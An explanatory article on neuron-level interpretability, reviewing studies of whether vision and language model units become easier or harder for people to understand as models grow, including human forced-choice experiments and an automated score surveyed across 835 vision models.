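# Neuron-level interpretability and model scale in vision and language networks

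## Units, scale and the ways legibility is measured

Neuron-level interpretability is the study of what the individual components of an artificial neural network respond to. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the area of machine-learning research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. A network consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Training on data determines its numerical settings, called weights or parameters, so nobody chooses them one by one. A person can print out every number in a model and still not know what any of them is for. Legibility is how well a person can understand these internals.

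Models have grown by orders of magnitude since the early 2010s, and researchers have asked whether this growth makes individual components easier or harder to understand. The answer matters to AI safety researchers who hope to inspect a model's internals before deployment, because inspection would be much less useful if it worked only on weak models.

### What a unit computes

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of activations called a channel. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*,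 average that map into one number per image and treat the channel as a single unit. "Unit" means either a neuron or a channel averaged over the image.

One well-studied family of units sits in an early layer of InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier also called GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found channels there that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each channel responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. In addition to inspecting images, the researchers rotated ones that activated one detector and watched its response fade as its neighbour's rose. They also worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, then set weights by hand to follow it, and the result behaved much like the original. They concede that they could have missed a rare second trigger.

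A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its neurons produces an activation at every token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) compared neurons against a simple baseline, a table of a neuron's average activation for each token, and found some neurons that respond to similes. The table predicts activations well when a neuron merely detects a particular word, but badly when it responds to similes. A word such as "like" opens a simile in one sentence and not in the next, so the neuron has to use the surrounding text.

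### Why researchers start with single units

The habit of studying neurons individually comes partly from neuroscience, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel classified cells in the cat's visual cortex by recording from them one at a time. Studying single units may also help explain larger structures in a network. Olah and colleagues describe a car-detecting unit in InceptionV1 that draws on earlier units for wheels at the bottom of its field of view and for windows at the top. If each unit represents one thing, the weight between two units is easy to interpret, so a positive weight from a wheel unit to the car unit means that a wheel in that position is evidence for a car.

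These measurements assume that features, meaning properties of the input such as a curve or a dog's snout, line up with individual units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason why they might. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, have no activation function. One could mix the entries of the embeddings and adjust the next set of weights to compensate without changing what the model computes, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean anything. An activation function doesn't guarantee that features line up with neurons, though, and the paper reports that neurons that cleanly match one feature seem rare in large language models. Zimmermann and colleagues explicitly adopt the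 assumption for vision. They note that people predict what single units respond to better than chance, but acknowledge that this doesn't exclude other ways of encoding features.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it was detecting something that cats and cars share, and concluded that it wasn't. The same network's dog-head detector isn't polysemantic, because it responds to one thing, a dog's head, whether the head faces left or right. Polysemantic units make weights harder to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. Such units are also common. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, claims that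 every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic image or text models has found some.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer in superposition encodes more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap slightly, which causes little trouble as long as the features seldom occur together. InceptionV1 seems to do this with cars. One layer has a fairly pure car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Superposition in a layer's neurons implies polysemantic neurons, but the reverse doesn't hold, as the researcher Neel Nanda notes in a glossary quoted in the same LessWrong essay. A layer could have exactly as many features as neurons and still mix features within a neuron.

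A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the model under study, to separate the features mixed together in that layer's neurons. It learns to reconstruct each set of activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. If the layer holds sparse features in superposition, the entries should match single features more closely than the neurons do. Researchers then interpret the feature directions instead of the neurons.

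### What "larger" can mean

Scale refers to at least three quantities. Parameter count is the number of weights. The amount of training data is measured in images or tokens. Compute is the amount of arithmetic used in training, and for a given model it rises with training time. Developers choose the model size, data and training time. Task performance, such as the share of test images a classifier labels correctly, is a separate quantity that results from those choices. All of these usually rise together, so people switch between them without noticing.

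Differences between named models are easy to mistake for effects of scale. Zimmermann and colleagues studied nine vision models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. ConvNeXt-B also has a different architecture and classifies images more accurately, so a difference in legibility between the two could come from size, architecture or accuracy. The same problem affects their comparison of training data. The ordinary ResNet-50 was trained on about a million labelled photographs from ImageNet, while its CLIP counterpart was trained on 400 million images from LAION. The CLIP version was also trained to match images with captions rather than to assign category labels. Comparing ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50 comes closer to isolating parameter count, because WideResNet-50 is a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers.

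Researchers can avoid much of this confounding by training a family of models with the same recipe and varying one quantity at a time, or by saving copies of a single model as it trains. Bills and colleagues ran separate experiments on the size of the model whose neurons they explained and on how long it had trained. Off-the-shelf vision models mostly don't allow this kind of control.

### What researchers expected

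The best-known prediction is that as models get stronger, their legibility falls, rises and falls again. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) made this prediction widely known. The forum post, by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, sets out the thinking of Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Very simple models are legible; for example, one can read the coefficients of a linear regression directly. Somewhat stronger models are harder to read because, on Olah's theory, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. This is the "valley of confused abstractions". Past the valley, concepts become crisper until the model performs at around human level. Beyond that, they stay crisp but become alien, and legibility drops again.

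Olah commented under Hubinger's post that it described his views pretty accurately, and he explained what he meant by "alien". Asked about the Go program AlphaGo Zero, he guessed that a strong system would have abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them and that take more and more effort to understand. The final decline in legibility would then mean, at least at first, that the abstractions become harder for people to understand, but not impossible. Hubinger thought that even this decline might occur only when people read the network unaided, and that for a person with strong AI assistance, legibility might level off or keep rising.

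The evidence for the curve was thin, and Olah has been frank about this. In a comment on a later post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, he wrote that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. Behind it lay a series of informal observations:

- A model that classifies handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand.
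- Adding one hidden layer makes it very hard to understand.
- Large convolutional models trained on small images are perhaps slightly easier.
- AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, is noticeably more legible, and InceptionV1 more so still.

The last step of the curve, from AlexNet to InceptionV1, is hard to reconcile with a claim that legibility increases with size. InceptionV1 is more legible and more accurate than AlexNet, but it has 6.8 million parameters to AlexNet's roughly 60 million. If the observation holds up, it supports a link between legibility and task performance, or perhaps architecture, since legibility rises here while parameter count falls. The horizontal axis, labeled "model strength", does not distinguish size from performance.

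Olah also listed rival explanations for the pattern, though he suspected a mixture of causes. Models that overfit by memorising details of a small dataset may develop features that are harder to read, and ImageNet models may look more legible only because their dataset is harder to memorise. The more legible models may for some reason have less superposition. The pattern may also be specific to vision models, or even to the ones he studied.

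Language models give some reason to doubt the vision explanation. In an exchange reproduced in the post, Nanda doubted that the valley exists in language, because transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that this fits the curve if single-layer transformers are on the first slope and large models are still in the valley. But a curve with two falls and a rise can fit almost any trend when nobody has established where the models lie along it. Another commenter suggested that people might be plotting different things. A tiny transformer may be almost fully understood but do very little, so as models get stronger, people could understand a larger number of their abilities but a smaller share of the total.

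In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues gave two explicit reasons to expect units to become easier to interpret with scale, though their tests found no improvement. The first was that models trained on larger datasets make decisions more like people's, in that they tend to make mistakes on the same images. These models may rely on the same features as people, which should make their units easier for people to recognise. The second was that models with more parameters have more units available to represent features. They should therefore rely less on superposition, making the images that activate any one unit less ambiguous.

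Both arguments have a gap. The argument from data draws conclusions about a model's individual units from its outputs, and Daniel Filan had already objected to a similar inference in a review under Hubinger's post. He pointed out that people's concepts are easy for other people to understand, yet neuroscientists have great difficulty recovering them from the brain's wiring. A network could likewise use human concepts but store them in a form that no single unit reveals. The argument from parameter count holds only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of units. A larger model may well use its extra room to learn more features, which could leave the units just as crowded.

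### Three kinds of measurement

There is no agreed yardstick for legibility, and researchers have mostly used three procedures.

The most direct way to measure legibility is to have people predict what a unit does. In the forced-choice task that Zimmermann and colleagues used, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine from the opposite end of its range. The images are either natural exemplars from a dataset or feature visualisations, which a program synthesises to make the unit's activation as high or as low as possible. The participant then sees two new photographs and picks the one that activates the unit more. The share of correct answers is the unit's human score, and guessing gives 50%.

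Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing each of the roughly seven thousand units in GoogLeNet with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around 25,000 US dollars. This expense led to automated versions of the task, in which a program computes how closely each of the two new photographs resembles the example images and picks the closer match. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is an estimate of the human score obtained in this way.

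The third procedure, common for language models, uses written descriptions of neurons. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), describe the version that Bills and colleagues devised, which involves three models. The subject model is the one under study, which in the main experiments is the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. An explainer, GPT-4, receives texts together with a neuron's activations on them and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also GPT-4, receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activations on further texts. The explanation score is usually the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values and around 0 when they are useless.

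Scores from different procedures can't be compared directly, and their different zero points are the least important reason. Even if a human score were rescaled so that guessing counted as zero, it would still measure recognition, while an explanation score measures how much of a neuron's behaviour fits into a short description. For example, the natural exemplars of a unit that responds to feathers will mostly show birds, so a participant who thinks it is a bird detector will pick the right photograph nearly every time. The cat-and-car neuron may also get a good human score despite its polysemanticity, because if the example images include both cats and cars, a participant can easily match a new picture of a car. A one-line explanation that mentions only cats would miss the cars.

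The procedures also sample different parts of a unit's behaviour. The easiest version of the forced-choice task uses photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activations, and people do much worse when the photographs are less extreme. Explanation scores depend just as heavily on the choice of texts. Top-and-random scoring mixes strongly activating texts with random ones, while random-only scoring uses only random texts, on which many neurons are inactive most of the time. The same explanation of the same neuron can get quite different scores under the two methods.

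Scores also depend on the models used to measure legibility. A low explanation score may mean that the neuron is hard to describe, that the explainer described it badly, or that the simulator misapplied a good description. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores improve slowly with a larger explainer, which shows that some of the shortfall comes from outside the subject model. The MIS has a similar problem wherever its computed similarity differs from what people see. A drop in score from one model to the next is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and doesn't by itself establish a drop in legibility. A study that finds no improvement has not shown a drop in either.

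High scores also call for caution. Huang and colleagues (2023) use two stricter tests of a verbal explanation in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The neuron should activate on all texts that refer to the stated concept and on no others, and it should causally affect how the model handles that concept. They applied both tests to GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons showed little or no causal effect of the kind described.

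## Forced-choice experiments with people on nine vision models

### How a trial works

In the forced-choice task, nine reference images that strongly activate a unit appear on the right of the screen, and nine that weakly activate it appear on the left. Two query images appear between them. These are always photographs and come from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the query image that better matches the images on the right.

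For example, the right-hand block might include a dog, a seal and a bear facing the camera, and the left-hand block might include bridges and plates of food. If the query images are a fox and a suspension bridge, nearly everyone will pick the fox. Nobody tells the participant what to look for or that the images relate to a neural network. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 beside the chosen image to indicate confidence, and a coloured frame then shows whether the choice was right.

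Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) devised the task for *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). They wanted to test whether feature visualisations help people predict a unit's response. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of GoogLeNet. They were right 92% of the time with natural exemplars, 82% with feature visualisations and, with no reference images, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also answered almost four seconds faster with natural exemplars. The researchers had included natural exemplars only as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them.

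In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, experts did no better than lay people, which suggested that later studies could rely on crowd workers. Borowski and colleagues also varied the number and kind of reference images. People scored 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. With feature visualisations, the same change raised scores only from 64% to 72%. Three participants later stressed to the researchers how important the weakly activating images had been to their decisions.

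These scores are best read as an upper bound, because the researchers chose conditions to help people do as well as possible, including query images from the very ends of each channel's range.

### Why feature visualisations can mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that feature visualisations explain units better than photographs do. In principle they should, because they can leave out everything in a photograph that doesn't affect the unit. The paper first shows that a feature visualisation can be completely wrong about a unit. The researchers added a small circuit to GoogLeNet containing a classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the response of a feather-detecting unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut-detecting unit when it is synthetic. The resulting unit acts as a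 feather detector on every ordinary photograph, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A network like this would have to be built deliberately, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the unmodified network. They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. If the feature visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the network, the activations for photographs of a class were about as dissimilar to those for that class's feature visualisation as to those for photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity increased only in the last third.

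The check covers the last layer of one network, so it is indirect evidence about the hidden units that people judge in the forced-choice task. Still, it means that people may score badly with feature visualisations because of the visualisation rather than the unit. Scores with natural exemplars are therefore better evidence about the models, although they also have problems.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, nobody can reliably predict its response to a new image from the inputs that activate it most and least. This is because many different functions share the same highest and lowest points. The proof covers the worst case, and units in trained networks may be more predictable, but it gives a reason to test people on images whose activations fall between those extremes.

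### The 2023 experiment

Zimmermann and colleagues took the task from one network to nine. They chose the models to vary along four lines:

- Parameter count runs from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.
- Architecture varies in width and depth (GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201) and in the basic building block. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, while ConvNeXt-B is a recent convolutional design.
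- Training data varies between the ordinary ResNet-50 and ViT-B and their CLIP counterparts, which learned from far more images, with captions.
- Adversarial robustness varies between the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained to withstand tiny, deliberate image changes that fool most classifiers.

The researchers drew 84 units from each model. They picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because convolutional networks have most of their units in later layers and a simple random draw would have favoured those. The eligible layers were the last layers of each block in GoogLeNet and the feedforward layers in the vision transformers, while in the other networks they included convolution and normalisation layers, so the kind of unit varies somewhat with the model.

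Thirty crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged each unit with each type of reference image. Each worker completed 40 real trials, at least five practice trials and five "catch" trials with obvious answers. Testing one model with one type of reference image took 63 workers. The researchers prepared several trials per unit with different photographs so that no unit's score would depend on a single set of images.

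The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, but the results use only the 76,000 that passed quality checks. They rejected workers who failed more than one catch trial, rushed through the instructions or clicked the same position nearly every time. About 10,600 responses were rejected only because the worker had taken part before.

Researchers had tuned the standard feature visualisation method mainly on GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that its settings didn't carry over well to other models. In extreme cases, two units in the same layer needed different settings. They therefore wrote a procedure that adjusts the most important settings for each unit and ensures that the synthetic images activate it at least as strongly as any photograph does. They couldn't revisit every design choice, so GoogLeNet may still have some advantage. They left the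 two vision transformers out of the feature visualisation tests because the only available method relied on adding large-scale noise to the images, which they considered little better than a random search. Seven models therefore have scores for feature visualisations, and all nine have scores for natural exemplars.

### Scores across the nine models

People scored about 80% on all nine models with natural exemplars, and did worse with feature visualisations on every model tested. They scored lower on ConvNeXt and ViT, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest, but most of the differences between pairs of models were not statistically significant.

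Zimmermann and colleagues state this result more strongly in some places than in others. In the body of the paper they report no practically relevant differences between any of the models. In the abstract they write that the newest models appear less interpretable, "hinting at a regression", and on their project page they call GoogLeNet more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art models. The first description fits the data best. The low scores of ConvNeXt and ViT are evidence against the idea that newer and larger models have more legible units, but only weak evidence that legibility has declined.

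ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the human scores either, at least with natural exemplars. The models' accuracy ranges from about 60% to 85%, while their human scores vary much less. With feature visualisations, scores fell as accuracy rose. This decline is hard to interpret because researchers developed the method for GoogLeNet, one of the less accurate models. The more accurate models may have units that are harder to understand, or the method may suit those models less well.

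The researchers also used an existing benchmark to rank the models by how closely their decisions resemble people's. The more human-like models did not get higher scores. This goes against the argument that human-like mistakes point to features people recognise, and suggests that models with more human-like errors don't have individual units that are easier to recognise.

People scored significantly higher with feature visualisations of the robust ResNet-50 than with those of the ordinary one, and among the seven models only GoogLeNet was comparable. Researchers had expected robust training to help in this way because noisy patterns that mean nothing to a person can strongly activate an ordinary network, and robust training removes many of those patterns. Even for the robust model, natural exemplars helped people far more than feature visualisations did. In a few models, the units that people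 understood well from photographs tended to be ones they also understood well from feature visualisations, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no general trend. A unit's score therefore depends to some extent on the type of explanation as well as on the unit.

Comparing layers within a model gives the clearest sign that training makes a difference. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a layer's position and its average score with natural exemplars, which would be 1 if every layer scored higher than the one before. It was 0.64 for the CLIP version of ViT and 0.39 for the CLIP version of ResNet-50, both statistically significant. For the ordinary versions it was 0.26 and 0.16, and none of the seven models trained without CLIP showed a significant correlation. The researchers suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier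 ones harder.

If so, a flat average for the whole model could conceal two opposite effects of training data. The correlations don't establish this, though, because a positive correlation could also arise if early layers became less legible while later ones stayed the same. The captions may also matter more than the number of images, perhaps by pushing the later layers towards things that people have words for.

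### Differences between units

Interpretability varies far more between units within a single model than between the models' averages. Zimmermann and colleagues released the participants' responses for 767 units, together with the images, confidence ratings and reaction times, as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). They hoped others would use it to work out why some units are easier to interpret than others and to develop automated measures, such as the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS).

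The study also tested whether a unit is easier to recognise if it responds to one spot in an image instead of a broad area, or if it responds to only a few images. Neither property predicted human scores well. For spatial contrast, the rank correlations with those scores ranged from -0.24 to 0.14 across the convolutional models, and measures of how rarely a unit is active did no better.

Noise in the scores makes such patterns harder to find. If people have an 80% chance of answering correctly for some unit, the standard error of its score from 30 responses is

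√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073,

or about 7 percentage points. A unit with a true score of 80% could easily come out anywhere between 66% and 94%. If all 84 units in a model had a true score of exactly 80%, about two of them would still score below 65% by chance. This calculation treats the 30 responses as independent. They aren't quite, since each set of photographs went to three people, and an unusually confusing set would mislead all three. The real error is probably somewhat larger. The IMI scores are good enough to separate very easy units from very hard ones, but a difference of 5 or 10 points between two units means little.

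### Query images away from the extremes

The 80% score comes from the easiest version of the task, so it may overstate how well people understand most units. To choose images for a unit, Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the ImageNet training photographs by how strongly they activate it. They used the top 180 as a pool for reference images and the next 20 as query images, and did the same with the photographs that activate the unit least. The strongly activating query images therefore all came from the top 200 of about 1.3 million photographs.

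The researchers then repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. They kept the reference images at the extremes but used less extreme query images, from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of each unit's activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of the dataset does, but about 13,000 photographs activate it even more.

With natural exemplars, scores dropped steeply at this first step away from the extremes and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers tested feature visualisations in a harder version only for ResNet-50, and people scored close to chance. A unit's score in the easy version barely predicted how much it would drop in the harder ones, and some of the units that seemed easiest to interpret at the extremes did poorly in the harder versions.

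The harder task might not be a fair test if a unit's strongest activations formed a separate cluster with its own kind of content, because the reference images would then illustrate one behaviour and the query images another. Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the end. They concluded that the easy and hard query images probably reflect the same behaviour.

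The plots are not quite conclusive, because they show units from GoogLeNet, while the harder trials used the two ResNets. A smooth curve can also come from a polysemantic unit, which might respond most strongly to cats and a little less strongly to cars, with plenty of overlap between them. Its nine reference images could then all be cats, which would not help a participant choosing between a car and something else. The low score would be justified in the sense that nobody could learn what the unit does from its top nine photographs. But the cause would be the choice of examples, and a wider selection might help.

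The researchers meant to use the same 80 units at every level of difficulty, but by mistake only 63 were the same throughout. When they looked at those 63 alone, the scores fell just as quickly.

Only two models went through the harder trials, so nobody knows how all nine compare on them. Those two have the same basic architecture and differ in how they were trained. This gap matters for the question of scale because models can look alike on an easy test and differ on a harder one. Moderately activating images also probably make up much more of what a unit normally responds to than its top 200 photographs do.

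### What guessing would score

The human score assumes that a person who knows nothing about what a unit detects will get 50%. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by repeating the task for two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activate the unit, which should reveal little or nothing about what it responds to. They left the block of weakly activating images unchanged.

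People still did better than chance. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%).

Participants probably chose by elimination. In the example with the fox and the suspension bridge, a participant can see that the suspension bridge belongs with the bridges on the left and pick the fox without looking at the right-hand block. Colin and colleagues show a real trial of this kind, in which the left-hand block makes it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, although it is hard to say what the unit does detect. The 2020 experiment supports this explanation, because people scored near chance without reference images, so the query images alone don't reveal the answer. Elimination may also explain part of the gain in scores when people saw two blocks of images.

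A related experiment had already produced a baseline above 50%. Zimmermann (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. Participants scored 60% without visualisations and 68% with them. The task was different, but there too, most of the margin above 50% was present without the explanation.

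The baseline differs between models, which affects comparisons between them. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more legible. When Colin and colleagues subtract each model's baseline from its score, the order reverses. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above (they give 27).

Subtracting the baseline doesn't account for the smaller room for improvement in a model with a higher baseline, but another correction does. If people truly recognise the unit in some share of trials and do only as well as the control group in the rest, that share equals the model's gain over its baseline divided by the gap between the baseline and 100%. This gives 23/40 (57.5%) for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 (56.9%) for ViT-B/32.

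| Model | Original score | Score with uninformative images | Points above baseline | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 | 56.9% |

On this measure ResNet-50 is only slightly ahead, so the reversal depends on the choice of correction, and no independent evidence shows which correction is right. The division seems more natural for a task with a ceiling, but it assumes that recognition and elimination work separately, and a participant who half-recognises a unit may well use both. Sampling error in the original scores and the baselines is also large enough that even the reversed gap of about 3 points could be due to chance.

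Elimination arguably deserves some credit too, because knowing what leaves a unit inactive is some knowledge of the unit. But most people mean much more than that by understanding a unit, and the control shows that participants can get a respectable-looking score by elimination without really grasping what the unit detects.

The control experiment weakens the ranking of the models more than it weakens the finding that scale didn't help. The two baselines differ by more than 6 points, twice the difference between the original scores. Nobody has measured baselines for the other seven models. If they vary as much, they could create or hide differences of several points, and the apparent advantage of GoogLeNet over ConvNeXt might shrink or grow. Colin and colleagues respond by dropping the forced choice and asking people to locate and describe features instead.

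### How far the result extends

ConvNeXt-B has only about 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues ran their experiment, the largest vision model had 22 billion parameters, nearly 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but its developers had not released the weights. The researchers thought that testing more models was unlikely to change the results drastically. That is a reasonable guess given the flat trend, but results from models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters can't rule out a change at a few billion.

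Parameter count and architecture change together across most of the nine models, so larger size could make neurons more legible while newer designs make them less so, leaving the average scores flat. Each model is also a single trained network, and with only nine of them, even a fairly strong relation between accuracy and legibility would be hard to detect.

All the photographs came from ImageNet, which is a natural choice for models trained on it but less so for the CLIP models, which learned from a much broader collection of captioned images. Some CLIP units may respond most to things that are rare in ImageNet, such as handwriting or cartoons. The top ImageNet photographs for such a unit would not show clearly what it responds to, so people might score badly on it even if it would be easy to recognise from better examples.

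Finally, the models may still differ by amounts too small for the experiment to detect. Zimmermann and colleagues planned it around differences of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In a pilot study, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 84 units per model, that implies a standard error of about 1.6 points for a model's average and 2.3 points for the difference between two models. The experiment could easily miss a difference of 3 or 4 points, and correcting for comparisons among 36 pairs of models raises the difference needed for significance to roughly 7 points in the strictest comparison. It would very probably have detected an improvement of 10 points from GoogLeNet to the larger models, unless differences in their baselines concealed it.

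## Automated measurement across 835 vision models

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues could afford to test people on only 767 units from nine models. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) had a program do the forced-choice task instead. They computed its Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) for more than 70 million units in 835 models, which took about 1,000 hours on GPUs. They estimated that the same survey with human participants would have cost more than a billion US dollars.

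The 2023 experiment found no improvement in interpretability with scale, and the survey's result was worse. Across the 835 models, those with higher accuracy tended to have lower interpretability scores.

### How the score is computed

Each task has the same parts as the human version, and the survey uses photographs as the reference images.

The program uses DreamSim to measure how much each query image looks like each reference image. DreamSim uses several vision models to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compares the lists by cosine similarity, which runs from -1 to 1. Its developers adjusted it to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

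For each query image, the program takes the average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The result should be higher for the correct query image. With invented numbers for the earlier example of the fox and the suspension bridge, the calculation looks like this:

| Query image | Similarity to strongly activating references | Similarity to weakly activating references | Difference |
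|---|---|---|---|
| Fox (correct) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Suspension bridge | 0.22 | 0.36 | -0.14 |

The program then subtracts the second difference from the first, which gives D = 0.20 - (-0.14) = 0.34. A sigmoid function converts D into the probability of a correct choice:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-D/0.16))

If D is zero, p is 50%. Here D/0.16 is 2.125, so p is about 89%. The MIS is the average of p over 20 tasks with different photographs. If 19 tasks gave this same result and D were −0.08 in the last, favoring the wrong image, p would be 38% in that task and the unit's MIS would be 0.87.

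The formula's only adjustable parameter is 0.16. The paper prints it as a multiplier, but the reported scores make sense only if it divides D. D is computed from cosine similarities and can't exceed 4, so multiplying by 0.16 would cap the score at about 0.65, but the paper reports scores up to 0.99. With division, typical scores of 0.80 to 0.91 correspond to D values between about 0.22 and 0.37, which are plausible for photographs.

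The MIS estimates the share of correct answers, but it also depends on how far ahead the right image is in each task. Two units could therefore get different scores even if both have the right image ahead in all 20 tasks.

### Checking the score against people

Zimmermann and colleagues set the parameter using a random 5% (about 38) of the units in the IMI dataset, which holds the human scores from 2023. They chose the value that brought the formula's scores into roughly the same range as the human scores. Because the formula has only one adjustable parameter, it is unlikely to merely fit quirks of that dataset.

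Averaged by model, the MIS has a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores (0.94 for rankings alone). The comparison covers 14 conditions rather than nine because two of the models were also tested on harder versions of the task. People scored much lower on those, so a good part of the correlation probably comes from the gap between easy and hard tasks. Two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, do about as well as DreamSim in this comparison, although they are clearly worse at predicting scores for individual units.

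For individual units, the correlation is 0.80 with DreamSim, 0.70 with DISTS and 0.50 with LPIPS. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated the noise in the human scores and estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reduces the noise by sorting the units into 20 groups by MIS and averaging the human scores in each group. The correlation between the group averages is 0.99.

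The researchers also tested whether MIS could predict how well people would do on new units. From each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, excluding units people had already judged. The high group's MIS averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the low group's averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. They recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to do the forced-choice task. As predicted, people did best on the high group and worst on the low group, with randomly chosen units in between, and both gaps were statistically significant.

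This is good evidence that the MIS can find very easy and very hard units. The correlation on the new data was 0.85, but choosing units from the two extremes tends to raise a correlation, so this figure doesn't show that the score works better on new units than on old ones.

None of these checks would reliably detect a bias of a few points that differs between models. If the MIS were three points too low for one architecture, for example, the correlation over individual units would hardly change. Such a bias matters because only a few points separate most of the models in the survey.

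### What the survey found

Nearly all of the 835 models come from timm, a widely used library of vision models. They vary in architecture and training data, but all were trained on ImageNet, at least in a final stage. The survey covers every unit outside the first and last layers, except units whose activation is practically constant. Such units are usually rare, but they make up more than 5% of the total in 22 models.

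The models' average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. This fits GoogLeNet's reputation among interpretability researchers and Olah's informal observation that it was easier to read than AlexNet. Most models have similar scores, and the larger differences are at the top and bottom of the ranking.

The models' scores in the survey span only about 11 points, barely more than the 10-point difference used to plan the 2023 experiment. Even if the MIS matched human results perfectly, most pairs of models would differ by less than the researchers had considered important.

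Models differ mainly in their lowest-scoring units. The best units score around 0.95 in nearly every model, while the 5th percentile, the score that 5% of a model's units fall below, varies much more than the average. The researchers plotted the scores of 15 models chosen for their low, medium or high spread. In models with a low or medium spread, the scores form a single peak with a tail towards lower values. In those with the highest spread, the scores form two peaks, one at about the usual level and one just above 0.5, where the program does little better than chance.

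A fairly small group of near-chance units can noticeably lower a model's average. If ordinary units average 0.90 and near-chance units average 0.55, making 14% of a model's units near-chance lowers its average from 0.90 to 0.85, although the other 86% are as easy to recognise as before. Someone inspecting such a model can still read most of its units but not the rest, which is quite different from every unit becoming slightly harder to read.

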